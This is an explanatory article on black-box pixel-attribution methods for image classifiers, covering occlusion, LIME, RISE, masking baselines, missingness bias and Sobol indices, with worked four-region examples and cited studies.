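# Black-box pixel rankings and heat maps for image classifiers

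## What an outside observer can learn about an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a label for it, such as "ladybug", "sheep" or "pneumothorax". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of arithmetic operations. The coefficients in those operations come from training on labelled pictures, not from an engineer's design, so even the people who built a classifier can rarely trace how it got from the pixels to the label. With one family of methods, an observer doesn't need to look inside the program. The observer hides parts of a picture, runs the classifier again, and works out from the changes in its output which pixels mattered. The result is usually a ranking, which orders the pixels by importance, or a heat map, which shows their importance as colours over the picture.

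### Labels, scores and levels of access

Most classifiers compute more than a label. The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* turns a colour image into 1,000 probabilities, one for each class in their version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The label is the class with the highest probability. Each of these numbers, between 0 and 1, is a class score, or the classifier's confidence in that label. Class scores need not add up to 1. In a sample response in the documentation of Google Cloud's image-labelling service, "Town" scores 0.85, "Night" 0.80 and "Alley" 0.71, which is reasonable if one picture can show all three. Medical software often uses a scale of 0 to 100 instead. The commercial chest X-ray tool in *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* gives a score on this scale for each of ten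 findings.

How much an observer can see depends on the level of access. At the lowest level, each query (one run of the classifier on one image) returns only a label. At the second level, it also returns class scores. At the third, the observer can also read the network's inner layers and its gradients, which give the change in a class score for a very small change in a pixel or an inner value.

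An observer who sees a classifier's scores can detect changes that the labels alone don't show. Suppose that covering a dog's ear lowers the score for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.6. The score shows that the ear matters, but the label is "dog" both times. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) defines the LIME method for classifiers that output either a probability or a yes or no. RISE, a later method, needs the score.

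Different fields define these levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as designing inputs and analysing outputs, white-box access as full access to weights and gradients, and grey-box access as anything in between, including access to a system's sampling probabilities. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also counts log-probabilities as grey-box. Researchers who explain image classifiers mostly define black-box more broadly. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) calls a method black-box if it has no access to the architecture, gradients or internals, and grey-box if it needs something like the gradient. This usage suits the subject better, and it makes any method that reads only inputs and outputs black-box,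 whether or not the outputs include class scores.

Real systems can also fall between two levels of access. Damar and Yaman (2026), in *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, evaluated a commercial chest X-ray system in a Turkish emergency department. The software computes a score from 1 to 100 for each of eight findings and reports a finding when its score is above 50, but the researchers had no access to scores of 50 or below. They had to treat the output as yes or no and could not examine the system's behavior at other thresholds. Someone who masked parts of such a radiograph could see a score fall from 90 to 55, but could not see its value if it fell to 50 or below.

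### Why outside access may be all there is

The most common obstacle to seeing a classifier's internals is that the classifier is proprietary. Chockler and colleagues name healthcare as a field where networks are proprietary, and note that such a system may reveal only its top label. *A Conceptual Framework for Applying Ethical Principles of AI to Medical Practice* describes many commercial medical systems the same way. In *MRxaI*, which tests explanation tools on a brain-tumour classifier, Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023) point out that even purely academic teams may be reluctant to share a model's internals with one another.

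In *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) reviewed 268 studies that five leading radiology journals published in 2022. Of the 113 that developed deep-learning models, 13 (11.5%) released enough for another group to run the model on new data. Another team offered its trained network on request, under an agreement that restricted its use. These are research models, and outsiders cannot query a model whose makers release nothing. Black-box methods help when someone sells the classifier as a sealed product or offers it as an online service.

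An observer with full access to a classifier may still prefer a black-box method, because the same method runs on any classifier. Grad-CAM, a popular white-box method, computes its map from gradients at the last convolutional layer of a network, so the map is only as fine as that layer. Blake and colleagues mention a brain-scan network whose layer measured 3 × 3 × 3 cells, which made the map too coarse for clinical use when stretched over a scan of 120 × 120 × 120. Black-box methods take more computation, however. Grad-CAM needs one backward pass through the network, while Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, used 8,000 masked images to explain a single prediction of ResNet50, a widely used classifier.

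### One image, after the fact

Pixel rankings and heat maps are local explanations, so each one covers a single image and a single label. A global explanation covers a whole class, and an outside observer can produce that kind too. *UNBOX* (2026), for example, uses only output probabilities to find short text descriptions that strongly activate a class. Neither kind can replace the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, a feature that matters to a classifier's behaviour in general may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. If a classifier labelled one photograph "ladybug" because of the spots, it may have labelled the next one "ladybug" for a different reason.

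Pixel rankings and heat maps are also post hoc explanations, meaning that they are applied to a finished classifier that was not designed to be explainable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often confuse. Interpretability is the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure. Explanation is a broad category that includes examples, rules and counterfactuals. Attribution is the narrow task of dividing one prediction into contributions from its features, which for an image are pixels or groups of pixels, so scoring pixels is attribution. The paper's central claim is that every attribution method relies on assumptions. For methods that hide parts of the input, the assumption it singles out is the choice of altered inputs to try.

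### The common procedure

Black-box methods for images differ a good deal in their mathematics, but nearly all of them fit one sequence.

1. Make masked copies. A mask is a pattern of ones and zeros that marks each pixel as visible (1) or hidden (0). In the masked copy, a baseline such as black, grey or a blur takes the place of the hidden pixels. Many methods hide whole regions, that is, groups of pixels, together.
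2. Query the classifier on every copy and record the label or the class score.
3. Turn the record into an importance score for each pixel or region. Here the methods differ most.
4. Sort the pixels from the highest score to the lowest.
5. Draw the scores as colours, usually on top of the original image.

Zeiler and Fergus used about the simplest method. They slid a grey square across a photograph, queried the network at each position, and plotted the probability of the correct class against the square's position, without any sorting. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the top label stayed "pomeranian" for most positions of the square. The probability of that class dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and when the square covered the face but left the ball visible, the top label became "tennis ball".

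The steps produce several different objects, which readers easily confuse because they all look like the same picture. The opening figure of Chockler and colleagues' 2026 article shows four of them in a row for a photograph of a ladybug.

| Object | What it is | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Image | The photograph of the ladybug | It is the input |
| Score map | One importance number for each pixel | From the answers to many queries |
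| Heat map | The score map in colour, over the photograph | By drawing |
| Sufficient set | Pixels that still get the label "ladybug" when a baseline hides all the others | From the ranking, with further queries |

The sufficient set for the ladybug takes up less than 1% of the image. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, that would be fewer than about 500 pixels. The ladybug's set is unusually small; the average in the same authors' experiments was between 3% and 5%. Whatever its size, a sufficient set is a different kind of object from a heat map. A heat map gives every pixel a warm or cold colour but doesn't show how many of the warm pixels are enough to produce the label. The sufficient set is known to be enough because the program tested it on the classifier and got the label back.

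### The black sheep

A score map is made for one label, which need not be the top one. Petsiuk and colleagues ran ResNet50 on a photograph of several sheep, one of them black. The network gave "sheep" 26% and "cow" 17%. Their map for "sheep" highlighted the white animals, and their map for "cow" highlighted the black one. In a second photograph, of two birds, the same network gave "bird" 100% and "person" 39%, and most of the evidence for "person" came from the bird on the left.

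An outside observer can learn this, but not from the label alone. The observer needs the second level of access, because without class scores nobody would have known that "cow" was a candidate.

Petsiuk and colleagues suggest that the network's training set may have contained few black sheep. Their wording makes clear that this is a guess, and the heat map cannot confirm it. Pixel scores locate the evidence for a label in this one picture, but the queries don't reveal what the network was trained on. An observer could recolour the black sheep and query again to test whether the colour of the wool makes the difference. Even if it did, the test would not show how the network came to depend on colour.

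### Four regions

Photographs have too many pixels to check by hand, so this example uses an imaginary image divided into four regions, A, B, C and D. The classifier keeps the image's original label exactly when C is visible or A and B are both visible.

Each region is either visible or hidden, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 masks. Eight of them show C, and all eight keep the label. Of the eight that hide C, two show both A and B, one with D and one without, and these two also keep the label. So ten of the 16 masks keep the label.

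| Result | Visible regions |
|---|---|
| Label kept (10 masks) | C, AC, BC, CD, ABC, ACD, BCD, ABCD, AB, ABD |
| Label lost (6 masks) | none, A, B, D, AD, BD |

C is enough for the label by itself, A and B are enough only together, and D never makes a difference. These situations are common in real photographs, where a wheel may be enough for "car", and so may a headlight together with a number plate. In this example, showing more of the image never loses the label, but with a real classifier it can.

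It can also mislead an observer who has label-only access and hides one region of the full image at a time. The label stays when A is hidden, because C is still there, and the same goes for B and D. It also stays when C is hidden, because A and B are still there. After four queries with no change, the observer might conclude that nothing in the picture matters. The observer has to hide regions in combination to discover that some of them do.

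### A short chronology

Zeiler and Fergus's early method slides a grey square across the image, hiding one patch at a time. They made their paper public in November 2013, and it appeared at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2014. LIME, which followed in August 2016, treats the classifier as a black box. It hides random combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs. RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues presented at the British Machine Vision Conference in 2018, uses no fixed regions and averages over thousands of random masks.

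The causal line of work began in March 2021 with *Compositional Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kroening and Sun, 2021), which proposed scoring pixels by their degree of responsibility for the label, a measure from the theory of causation. The paper focused on images in which something blocks part of the object, and it appeared at the International Conference on Computer Vision that year as *Explanations for Occluded Images*. Its program used the ranking to extract a set of pixels that suffices for the label, as an earlier tool, DeepCover, had done with a different ranking. The full account of the causal method, with a newer program named ReX, came out in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in June 2026.

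## Hiding part of an image and what that assumes

An image file has no empty pixels. Most classifiers take a grid of fixed size, with three colour values for each pixel, and every position must hold a number. Hiding a pixel therefore means giving it another value. For an image x, a mask z and a baseline b, the masked copy is

x′ = x · z + b · (1 − z),

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the baseline has 120, the masked copy has 200 at that spot when z is 1 and 120 when z is 0. A mask value of 0.5 would give 160, a blend. RISE relies on such blends. Petsiuk and colleagues draw small grids of random zeros and ones and enlarge them smoothly, so that regions fade out instead of stopping at a sharp edge.

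The observer wants to know the classifier's output without a region, but the query only gives its output when that region is filled with b. The two outputs are the same only if b is evidence neither for nor against any label, and there may be no such b. A classifier has to return an output for every input. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, note that even an image of one solid colour gets a label, though a weak one.

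The rule for the four-region example depends only on which regions are visible, so using it assumes that whatever fills the hidden ones is neutral. If D were blacked out and the black fill itself made a real classifier change its answer, D would look important even though nothing in it mattered.

### Flat colours

The RISE formula has no baseline term because the method multiplies the image by the mask, which sets hidden pixels to zero. Whether zero means black depends on whether the image has already been normalised. Many programs normalise first, subtracting each colour channel's average over the training photographs and dividing by its standard deviation. Zero then stands for the average colour, which is a dull grey for ImageNet, and black is about −2. "Set to zero" can therefore mean either black or the average colour, and anyone who wants to reproduce a heat map has to know which one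 the classifier received.

The argument for setting hidden pixels to zero (black) comes from very simple models, in which each input is multiplied by a weight and a zero adds nothing to the sum. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, point out that this argument no longer holds if the network adds constants or the observer masks only part of the image. Black is then as arbitrary as any other colour. A patch filled with the average colour is also atypical, because photographs seldom contain perfectly uniform squares.

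Flat fills also leave the outline of the hidden region visible. Cutting out a bird along its contour, for example, gives the classifier a bird-shaped hole. For this kind of reason, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that a fixed value does not necessarily remove information, and that hiding pixels at random may even add some. The visible part can also mislead. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval piece of a photograph on a plain canvas, which a classifier may label "balloon" with a high score.

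### Noise, blur and borrowed content

Noise replaces each hidden pixel with a random value. This destroys shapes, but it assumes that the classifier won't treat random speckle as evidence for any class. Speckle is a texture, so a network that relies on texture could mistake it for gravel or cloth.

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings. It avoids hard edges but assumes that the evidence is in the fine detail. Its typical fault is that it leaves some evidence in place. Petsiuk and colleagues observe that a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the remaining coarse shapes. They therefore start from a blurred image in tests that add pixels, but use a constant value in tests that remove them.

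A generative model can instead paint plausible content into the gap. This assumes that the painted content is neutral, which is doubtful when the hidden region is informative, because a good generator given a dog's body may well paint the head back. Chanchal and colleagues object that the generator is another black box. A more careful variant fills the gap many times and averages the class scores, but needs many more queries.

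The last option is to paste in part of another image, which works best in controlled settings. *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026) uses photographs of birds on land or water, keeping the bird and swapping the background. It discards pairs in which the edit failed, changed other content or left conspicuous traces. Researchers don't normally check thousands of random masks this way. The pasted content can also affect the classifier's output, so the result compares two backgrounds (water and land) and doesn't measure the effect of having no background.

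### Hiding seals in four ways

A small experiment on drone photographs from Glacier Bay, Alaska, shows how much the choice matters. In *On Thin Ice*, Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues (2025) trained an object detector to find harbour seals on floating ice. A detector draws boxes around animals and is not a classifier, but hiding pixels works the same way. For each seal, their program altered one small region after another in or around the animal's box, always picking the one that lowered the detector's confidence most, until the confidence fell below 0.5 or the program ran out of steps. A flip means that the detector lost the seal.

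| What replaced the pixels | Flip rate | Mean fall in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0.75 |
| Average background colour | 97.33% | 0.97 |
| Random noise | 80.00% | 0.87 |
| Blur | 21.33% | 0.27 |

The first row is not comparable with the others. Zhou and colleagues report that black produced a successful edit in 40 of 76 images, and the 100% seems to cover only those 40. Over all 76, black's flip rate would be about 53%, well below the rates for the average colour and noise. They conclude from the black fill that the detector depends more on structure than on colour. But their error analysis shows that the detector sometimes mistakes black ice for a seal, so a black patch meant to hide a seal on pale ice may instead have been evidence for one.

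The weak effect of blur is easier to interpret, because a blurred seal still has the outline of a seal. In one photograph the detector's confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.77 under blur, and to zero under either noise or the flat fill. An observer who used only blur could have underestimated how much the animal's body mattered to the detector. With only flat colour, the observer could not have told whether confidence fell because the seal was missing or because a strange patch had appeared.

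### Missingness bias

Jain and colleagues studied this confusion systematically and named it missingness bias, a distortion caused by how a program represents missing pixels rather than by the loss of what they showed. They divided ImageNet photographs into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, blacked out more and more of them, and recorded the labels from a ResNet-50. With half of each image gone, the network had begun to classify the pattern of black squares, and its answers were concentrated in a few unrelated classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labeled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black.

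Labels also changed quickly when the program blacked out the least relevant squares first, so the loss of important content cannot be the main reason for the changes. By the time a quarter of the image was hidden, most of the new labels were barely related to the original ones.

Changing only the fill colour can substantially change the heat map for the same image and classifier. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each of the 28 pairs of colours. On the ResNet, two maps of the same image made with different colours agreed barely more than two random maps would.

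The usual measure of missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how often a classifier gives each label to clean images and to masked copies. Let q be the share of clean images that get a certain label, and p the share of masked copies that get it. The KL divergence is the sum of p · ln(p/q) over all labels, and it is zero when masking doesn't change the shares. If a classifier calls half of the clean scans "healthy" and half "tumour", but calls 80% of the masked copies "healthy", the divergence is 0.8 · ln 1.6 + 0.2 · ln 0.4, or about 0.19.

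This measure has two weaknesses. First, errors in opposite directions cancel. If masking changed ten predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten others from "healthy" to "tumour", the divergence would be zero. Second, some of the shift may be legitimate. When the mask covers the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable prediction for the visible part of the scan, but the measure counts it as bias.

### A visible tumour and the answer "healthy"

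In the clearest medical example, however, the tumour stays fully visible. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a classifier on brain scans. It labels one complete scan "tumour", and does the same when given only part of the relevant area. When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan instead, the label changes to "healthy". Across scans, masking still shifted predictions towards "healthy" when they left the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be, unmasked. A heat map built from such predictions would mark the irrelevant parts as evidence for the tumour.

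Masking also creates a security problem, because masked copies look unlike ordinary pictures. A dishonest developer can build a classifier that detects these copies and produces innocuous outputs for them. Sridhar and colleagues cite work in which this technique hides a model's use of race or gender from explanation tools.

Earlier remedies changed the network. Jain and colleagues retrained their ResNet on images with half the squares blacked out, and its labels became much more stable. But retraining requires access to the weights and produces a different classifier from the one that needed explaining.

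Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and correct its outputs. Their method, MCal, takes the raw scores s that the network computes before turning them into probabilities, and replaces them with

s′ = W · s + c,

where W is a square table of numbers and c a list with one number per class. The brain-scan task has four classes (three kinds of tumour and no tumour), so the correction has 16 + 4 = 20 adjustable numbers, against tens of millions in the network. Training uses pairs of a clean image and a masked copy, and moves the corrected answer for the copy towards the answer that the classifier gave for the clean image. The problem is convex, meaning that the search cannot get stuck in a second-best solution, and a fit took five seconds at most. The bias grows with the amount of masking, so they fit a separate correction for each sixteenth of the image hidden, and apply the one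 nearest to the copy at hand.

The tests used brain scans, chest X-rays and microscope images of breast tissue, with black as the baseline. On one of the three collections, the divergence fell from 0.170 to 0.0088. For two equally common classes, that would be a change from about a 78/22 split to about a 57/43 split. Filling with the average colour lowered the divergence only to 0.097 on the same collection. Accuracy on masked brain scans rose at every level of masking. LIME also tended to give less weight to the borders of the scans, where tumours are rare.

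Retraining the whole network did better than MCal on the brain scans, where it reduced the divergence to 0.00067, the lowest of any method. A single correction for all levels of masking usually did worse than retraining, which suggests that much of MCal's gain comes from fitting each level separately.

The choice of target is more questionable than the numbers. MCal learns to reproduce the classifier's answer for the unmasked image on every masked copy, even when the mask covers the tumour. It uses only the scores, so it cannot distinguish a hidden tumour from a visible one that the network has missed, and a correction that pulls answers back towards "tumour" will do so in both cases. The heat map also describes the classifier with this correction, but the hospital runs the classifier without it. The method needs scores, so an observer who gets only labels cannot use it.

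### Leaving pixels out altogether

Some networks don't need a baseline. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and converts each one into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. Its layers accept any number of tokens, so a program can delete the tokens for hidden patches. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer's predictions stayed spread over the classes, and when a label changed, the new one was usually related to the old one. Deleting tokens also removed the fill colour as a source of variation in LIME maps.

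Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, score each patch of an image by deleting it and recording how much the class score falls. An image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16. They used these scores to find images in which the classifier relied on watermarks or the background. But deleting one patch at a time misses evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the image, as in the four-region example.

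It is less clear that deletion removes the bias in general. A transformer trained on complete images has never been given a partial list of tokens either, so the evidence that it behaves well is empirical and comes mostly from ImageNet. In the tests by Sridhar and colleagues, a transformer that ignored the hidden patches had a divergence of 0.150 on the collection where the uncorrected figure was 0.170. This is a very small improvement, although part of the remaining divergence may be legitimate shift, which the measure cannot separate out. The architecture also does not help by itself, since the classifier that overlooked a visible tumour was a vision transformer given images with black patches.

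Convolutional networks such as ResNet slide small windows over a complete grid, so pixels cannot be removed from the input. Chanchal and colleagues propose switching off parts of the network instead. Their program, ConvAD, carries the mask through the layers along with the image and, at certain points, sets the internal values derived from hidden pixels to zero. When the mask hides nothing, the modified network provably gives the same output as the original. However, windows at the edge of a hidden region cover both hidden and visible pixels, so the hidden pixels still have some influence. With scattered masks, almost every window has this problem.

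The experiments compared ConvAD with four ways of filling pixels (minimum, maximum, mean and zero) on three networks and three image collections. Each method's sufficient set for an image was pasted onto 100 plain backgrounds to measure how often the network kept the label. ConvAD's sets kept it more often in most cases, and none of the four fill values was best throughout. For one photograph of an ibex, all four fills produced sets that were labelled "ibex" but contained no part of the animal. A set of pixels is sufficient only relative to a baseline, and here the label seems to have depended largely on the baseline.

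Deleting tokens and switching off inner values both require access to the program's internals, which a service that only accepts image files and returns scores doesn't provide. Anyone studying such a service still has to choose a baseline b. The most useful precaution is probably to repeat the analysis with several baselines and distrust any region whose score depends on which one is used.

### Are pixels causally independent?

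Using a masked copy also assumes that the visible pixels keep their values when others change. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) formally defines a set of variables as causally independent if setting some of them to new values never changes the rest. This assumption is false for many kinds of data. For example, if someone edits a patient's weight in a medical record but leaves the blood pressure alone, the record may describe a patient who could not exist.

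Black-box tools for images all assume, usually implicitly, that the visible pixels don't depend on the hidden ones. *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021) explicitly adopts this assumption because it makes the definitions much simpler. Without it, a method would need a model of how every visible pixel responds to the hidden ones, which no black-box method has.

Chockler and colleagues now defend independence as an accurate description of images, not just a convenient one. They argue that a classifier works on the data in the file, and that painting over one part of the file changes no other part. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) makes the same case, arguing that a photograph with random patches of colour over it is a valid image, as is one in which a real object stands in front of the subject.

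As a claim about files this is right, and it means that every mask describes a picture the classifier could receive. But the classifier's output for that picture may not be informative. Chockler and colleagues accept that the pixels of a photograph are strongly correlated, and say that masking disrupts only these correlations. But correlations are what a network learns from its training pictures. Photographs often show a person standing in front of a bus, but rarely a bus under a scatter of black squares. The ResNet that labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle had also received a valid file. Correlation also makes pixels redundant. Neighbouring pixels are often nearly the same, so hiding one may change little even when the area as a whole is decisive.

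Chockler and Halpern are more cautious than the later defence. They describe a device with two powered pixels, coupled so that the second stays dark when the first is lit. The classifier answers "active" if either is lit. If the power to the first pixel is cut, the second lights up and the answer is still "active". A masking program would instead darken the first pixel in the image file and leave the second dark, so the classifier would give the opposite answer. Chockler and Halpern think real images may contain causal connections of some kind, and note that no current method of explanation accounts for these.

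As an exception, Chockler and colleagues warn that treating the pixels as independent may give inaccurate results for concept bottleneck models and others that claim to learn causes and not just correlations. A concept bottleneck model first estimates concepts that people can name, such as the colour of a wing or the shape of a beak, and then derives the label from them.

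## Scoring pixels by averaging over masked copies

After the last query, the observer has a list of masks and the class score the classifier gave each masked copy. If each mask hides one patch, the simplest importance score for that patch is the original image's class score minus the masked copy's. This subtraction misses evidence that has a substitute elsewhere in the image, so later methods hide many parts at once and average the results.

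### One patch at a time

Let f(z) be the class score of the masked copy that mask z produces. The sliding-window method scores a patch by the drop in the class score when only that patch is hidden:

score of patch = f(all visible) − f(all visible except the patch).

Zeiler and Fergus plotted the label's probability instead of the drop, so their map has low values where this one has high values. A large drop means that the patch was evidence for the label. The score is negative when the label's probability rises without the patch. *Grad-CAM* (2016), whose appendix has maps of this kind for the label "tiger cat", treats such patches as possible signs of a competing class.

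When Petsiuk and colleagues compared this method with RISE, they moved a 64 by 64 pixel window 8 pixels at a time. On a 224 by 224 pixel image, that makes 21 positions in each direction, or 441 queries. Away from the borders, every pixel lies under 64 of these windows, and averaging the 64 drops gives the pixel one score. *Grad-CAM* tried six window sizes, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and settled on 35 by 35 as a good balance between sharp and smooth maps.

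Even this simple method can correct a wrong impression gained from looking at the network's internal features. In a photograph of a car that Zeiler and Fergus tested, the strongest feature in the top convolutional layer responded to the text on the car, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

The method fails on the four-region example, where hiding any single region leaves the label unchanged. If f is 1 when the classifier keeps the label and 0 otherwise, all four drops are 0 and the heat map is blank, even though six of the 16 masks change the label.

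According to Sarpong and Commey, this happens because the drop in class score measures only what a patch contributes when everything else is visible, not what it contributes to other combinations of patches. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a face, where covering one eye or the mouth may hardly change the class score, while covering both changes it a lot. A larger window would help only if the substitutes were close together. Because real class scores are graded, hiding one of two substitutes often causes at least a small drop, but that drop can greatly understate the importance of what the window covered.

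### RISE: the average score of a visible pixel

RISE hides about half of the image at a time, in thousands of random combinations. Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of pixel i as the class score to expect from a random mask, given that the mask shows pixel i:

S(i) = E[ f(z) | z(i) = 1 ].

If masks that show a pixel tend to get high class scores, the pixel gets a high importance score. Three steps turn this definition into something a program can compute. First, write the expectation as a sum over every possible mask m:

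S(i) = Σ f(m) · P(z = m | z(i) = 1).

Second, replace the conditional probability by P(z = m and z(i) = 1) divided by P(z(i) = 1). The numerator equals P(z = m) if m shows the pixel and 0 if m hides it, which is the same as m(i) · P(z = m). This gives

S(i) = Σ f(m) · m(i) · P(z = m) / P(z(i) = 1).

Third, nobody can query all the masks, so draw N of them at random and average:

S(i) ≈ (1 / (N · v)) · Σ f(zₙ) · zₙ(i),

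where v is the probability that a pixel is visible. In other words, the program multiplies each mask by the class score it received, adds up the masks and rescales the sum. The same N queries serve all pixels. They also serve all labels, because each query returns a score for every class, so the maps for "sheep" and "cow" in the black-sheep photograph need only one set of queries.

Some versions, such as the one in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), leave out the division by v. Every pixel has the same chance of being visible, so this changes the scale of the scores but not the order of the pixels.

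The result depends on which random masks the program draws. In tests on a weather model, *GeoXplain* (2026) compared RISE maps from independent draws and found that their average correlation rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024.

### How RISE makes its masks

Petsiuk and colleagues had two reasons not to switch pixels on and off independently. Scattered changes to single pixels can act like an adversarial attack, in which tiny alterations change the class score a lot. There are also far too many such masks, 2 to the power of 50,176 for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, for a sample of a few thousand to represent them. RISE therefore builds each mask from a small grid:

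1. Draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells and set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by bilinear interpolation, which fills in the values between cell centres smoothly. Each cell now measures 32 by 32 pixels.
3. Cut out a piece of 224 by 224 pixels at a random offset of up to 32 pixels in each direction.

The random offset moves the cell boundaries from mask to mask, so the final map doesn't show a fixed pattern of squares. Petsiuk and colleagues settled by trial on 4,000 masks for the VGG16 network and 8,000 for ResNet50. 8,000 is about 18 times the sliding window's 441 queries.

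The derivation assumes masks of zeros and ones, but the enlarged masks also contain values in between. A pixel at half brightness counts as half visible in the sum. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that, if one ignores this enlargement step, the RISE score is exactly the mean prediction with the pixel included. With the blended masks, it is a weighted version of that mean.

### Why an irrelevant region gets 0.625

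In the four-region example, a program can query the classifier with all 16 masks, so there is no sampling error. Each region is visible in eight of them.

| Region | Masks that show it | Of these, label kept | RISE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| B | 8 | 6 | 0.75 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| D | 8 | 5 | 0.625 |

Unlike the sliding window, RISE ranks the pixels correctly, with C first, A and B tied for second, and D last. But it gives D a score well above zero, even though D never affects the classifier's output.

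RISE scores a region by averaging the class score over the masks that show it, without subtracting the average over the masks that hide it. The classifier keeps the label for ten of the 16 masks, so the average over all masks is 0.625. Region D has no effect on the label, so the average over the masks that show D is also 0.625. The neutral value of a RISE map is therefore the average class score over all masks, and a region that counts against the label gets a lower value.

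Subtracting the average with the region hidden gives 0.75 for C (1 − 0.25), 0.25 for both A and B (0.75 − 0.5), and 0 for D, so the order stays the same. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) derives a similar result for a classifier that is only a weighted sum of its inputs. RISE then scores each input by its contribution to the sum, multiplied by one constant and added to another.

Because of the added constant, a RISE score of 0.6 may be high for one photograph and below neutral for another, depending on how well the classifier performs with half of the image missing. Reporting the average class score alongside RISE scores would help readers interpret them, and it needs no further queries.

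The neutral value also depends on v. If each region were visible 90% of the time, C would still score 1, but A and B would score 0.99 and D 0.981. With thousands of masks and some noise, A and D would be hard to separate. At 10% visibility, C would score 1, A and B 0.19, and D 0.109. The sliding window resembles very high visibility, because almost all of the image is always in view.

High visibility has advantages, though. Fel and colleagues also tested their random-mask method on a network that classifies film reviews, where it did worse than hiding one word at a time. They attribute this to their masks removing about half the words, often including ones critical to the decision. When they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, their method did about as well as hiding single words. The best value of v probably depends on how much of an input a classifier can lose before its output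 becomes uninformative.

### Grid size and small objects

Each cell of a 7 by 7 grid is 32 pixels wide. If a ladybug is only 16 pixels wide, most masks show or hide it together with the leaf around it, so the nearby leaf gets almost the same score as the insect. The random offset separates the insect from the leaf in some masks, but the map still shows a soft blob larger than the ladybug.

A finer grid makes smaller blobs possible, but fewer of its masks show a whole object. Ignoring the smoothing, an object of 64 by 64 pixels that lines up with the grid fills four cells of the 7 by 7 grid, so one mask in 16 shows it whole, or about 500 out of 8,000. On a 14 by 14 grid it fills 16 cells, and only one mask in 65,536 shows it whole, so a sample of 8,000 would most likely contain none. If the classifier can recognise the object only when all of it is visible, the finer grid gives almost no information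 about it.

*Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (Sakowicz, 2022) reports how grid size affected the maps in experiments with RISE. Grids with fewer than about 6 cells per side gave maps that settled quickly but were imprecise. With more than 12 cells per side, the maps were noisy unless the program used over 10,000 masks, and the small cells were less likely to cover or reveal a whole feature. However, finer grids tended to help when a photograph contained several objects of the same class.

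No single grid suits an image with both large and small objects. Petsiuk and colleagues report that RISE maps are sometimes noisy, especially when object sizes vary. In some failure cases, the map marked the important features but also had noise throughout the background.

### Sobol indices: shares of the variation

RISE's added constant disappears if the program measures variation instead of an average. The class score changes as the masks change, and Sobol indices split up the variance to show how much of it each region accounts for. Engineers and economists used these indices long before anyone applied them to images.

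Fel and colleagues treat the state of each region as an independent random variable. The variance of the class score then divides exactly into a share for each single region, a further share for each pair, one for each group of three, and so on. All the shares add up to 1. The first-order index of region i is its own share, without any combinations:

Sᵢ = Var( E[f | zᵢ] ) / Var(f).

The total index adds every combination in which the region takes part:

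Tᵢ = E[ Var(f | all regions except i) ] / Var(f).

The total index for region i measures how much the class score varies when only that region changes and all the others stay fixed, averaged over the settings of the others.

In the four-region example, the classifier keeps the label with probability 0.625, so Var(f) is 0.625 × 0.375, or 15/64. C can change the answer in the three quarters of settings of the other regions where A and B are not both visible. In each of these, f is 0 or 1 with equal probability and has variance 1/4. The average variance over all settings is 3/4 × 1/4 = 12/64, and dividing by Var(f) gives C a total index of 12/15, or 0.80. A can change the answer only when B is visible and C is hidden, which is a quarter of the settings. Its average variance is 1/4 × 1/4 = 4/64, so its total index is 4/15, or about 0.27. B has the same index as A. D never changes the answer,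 so its index is 0.

C alone accounts for 9/15 of the variance. A alone, B alone, and the combinations AB, AC, BC and ABC account for 1/15 each. The first-order indices are therefore 0.60 for C and 0.07 each for A and B, so most of the importance of A and B lies in combinations. The total indices of the four regions add up to 1.33 because each combination's share is counted in full for every region in it.

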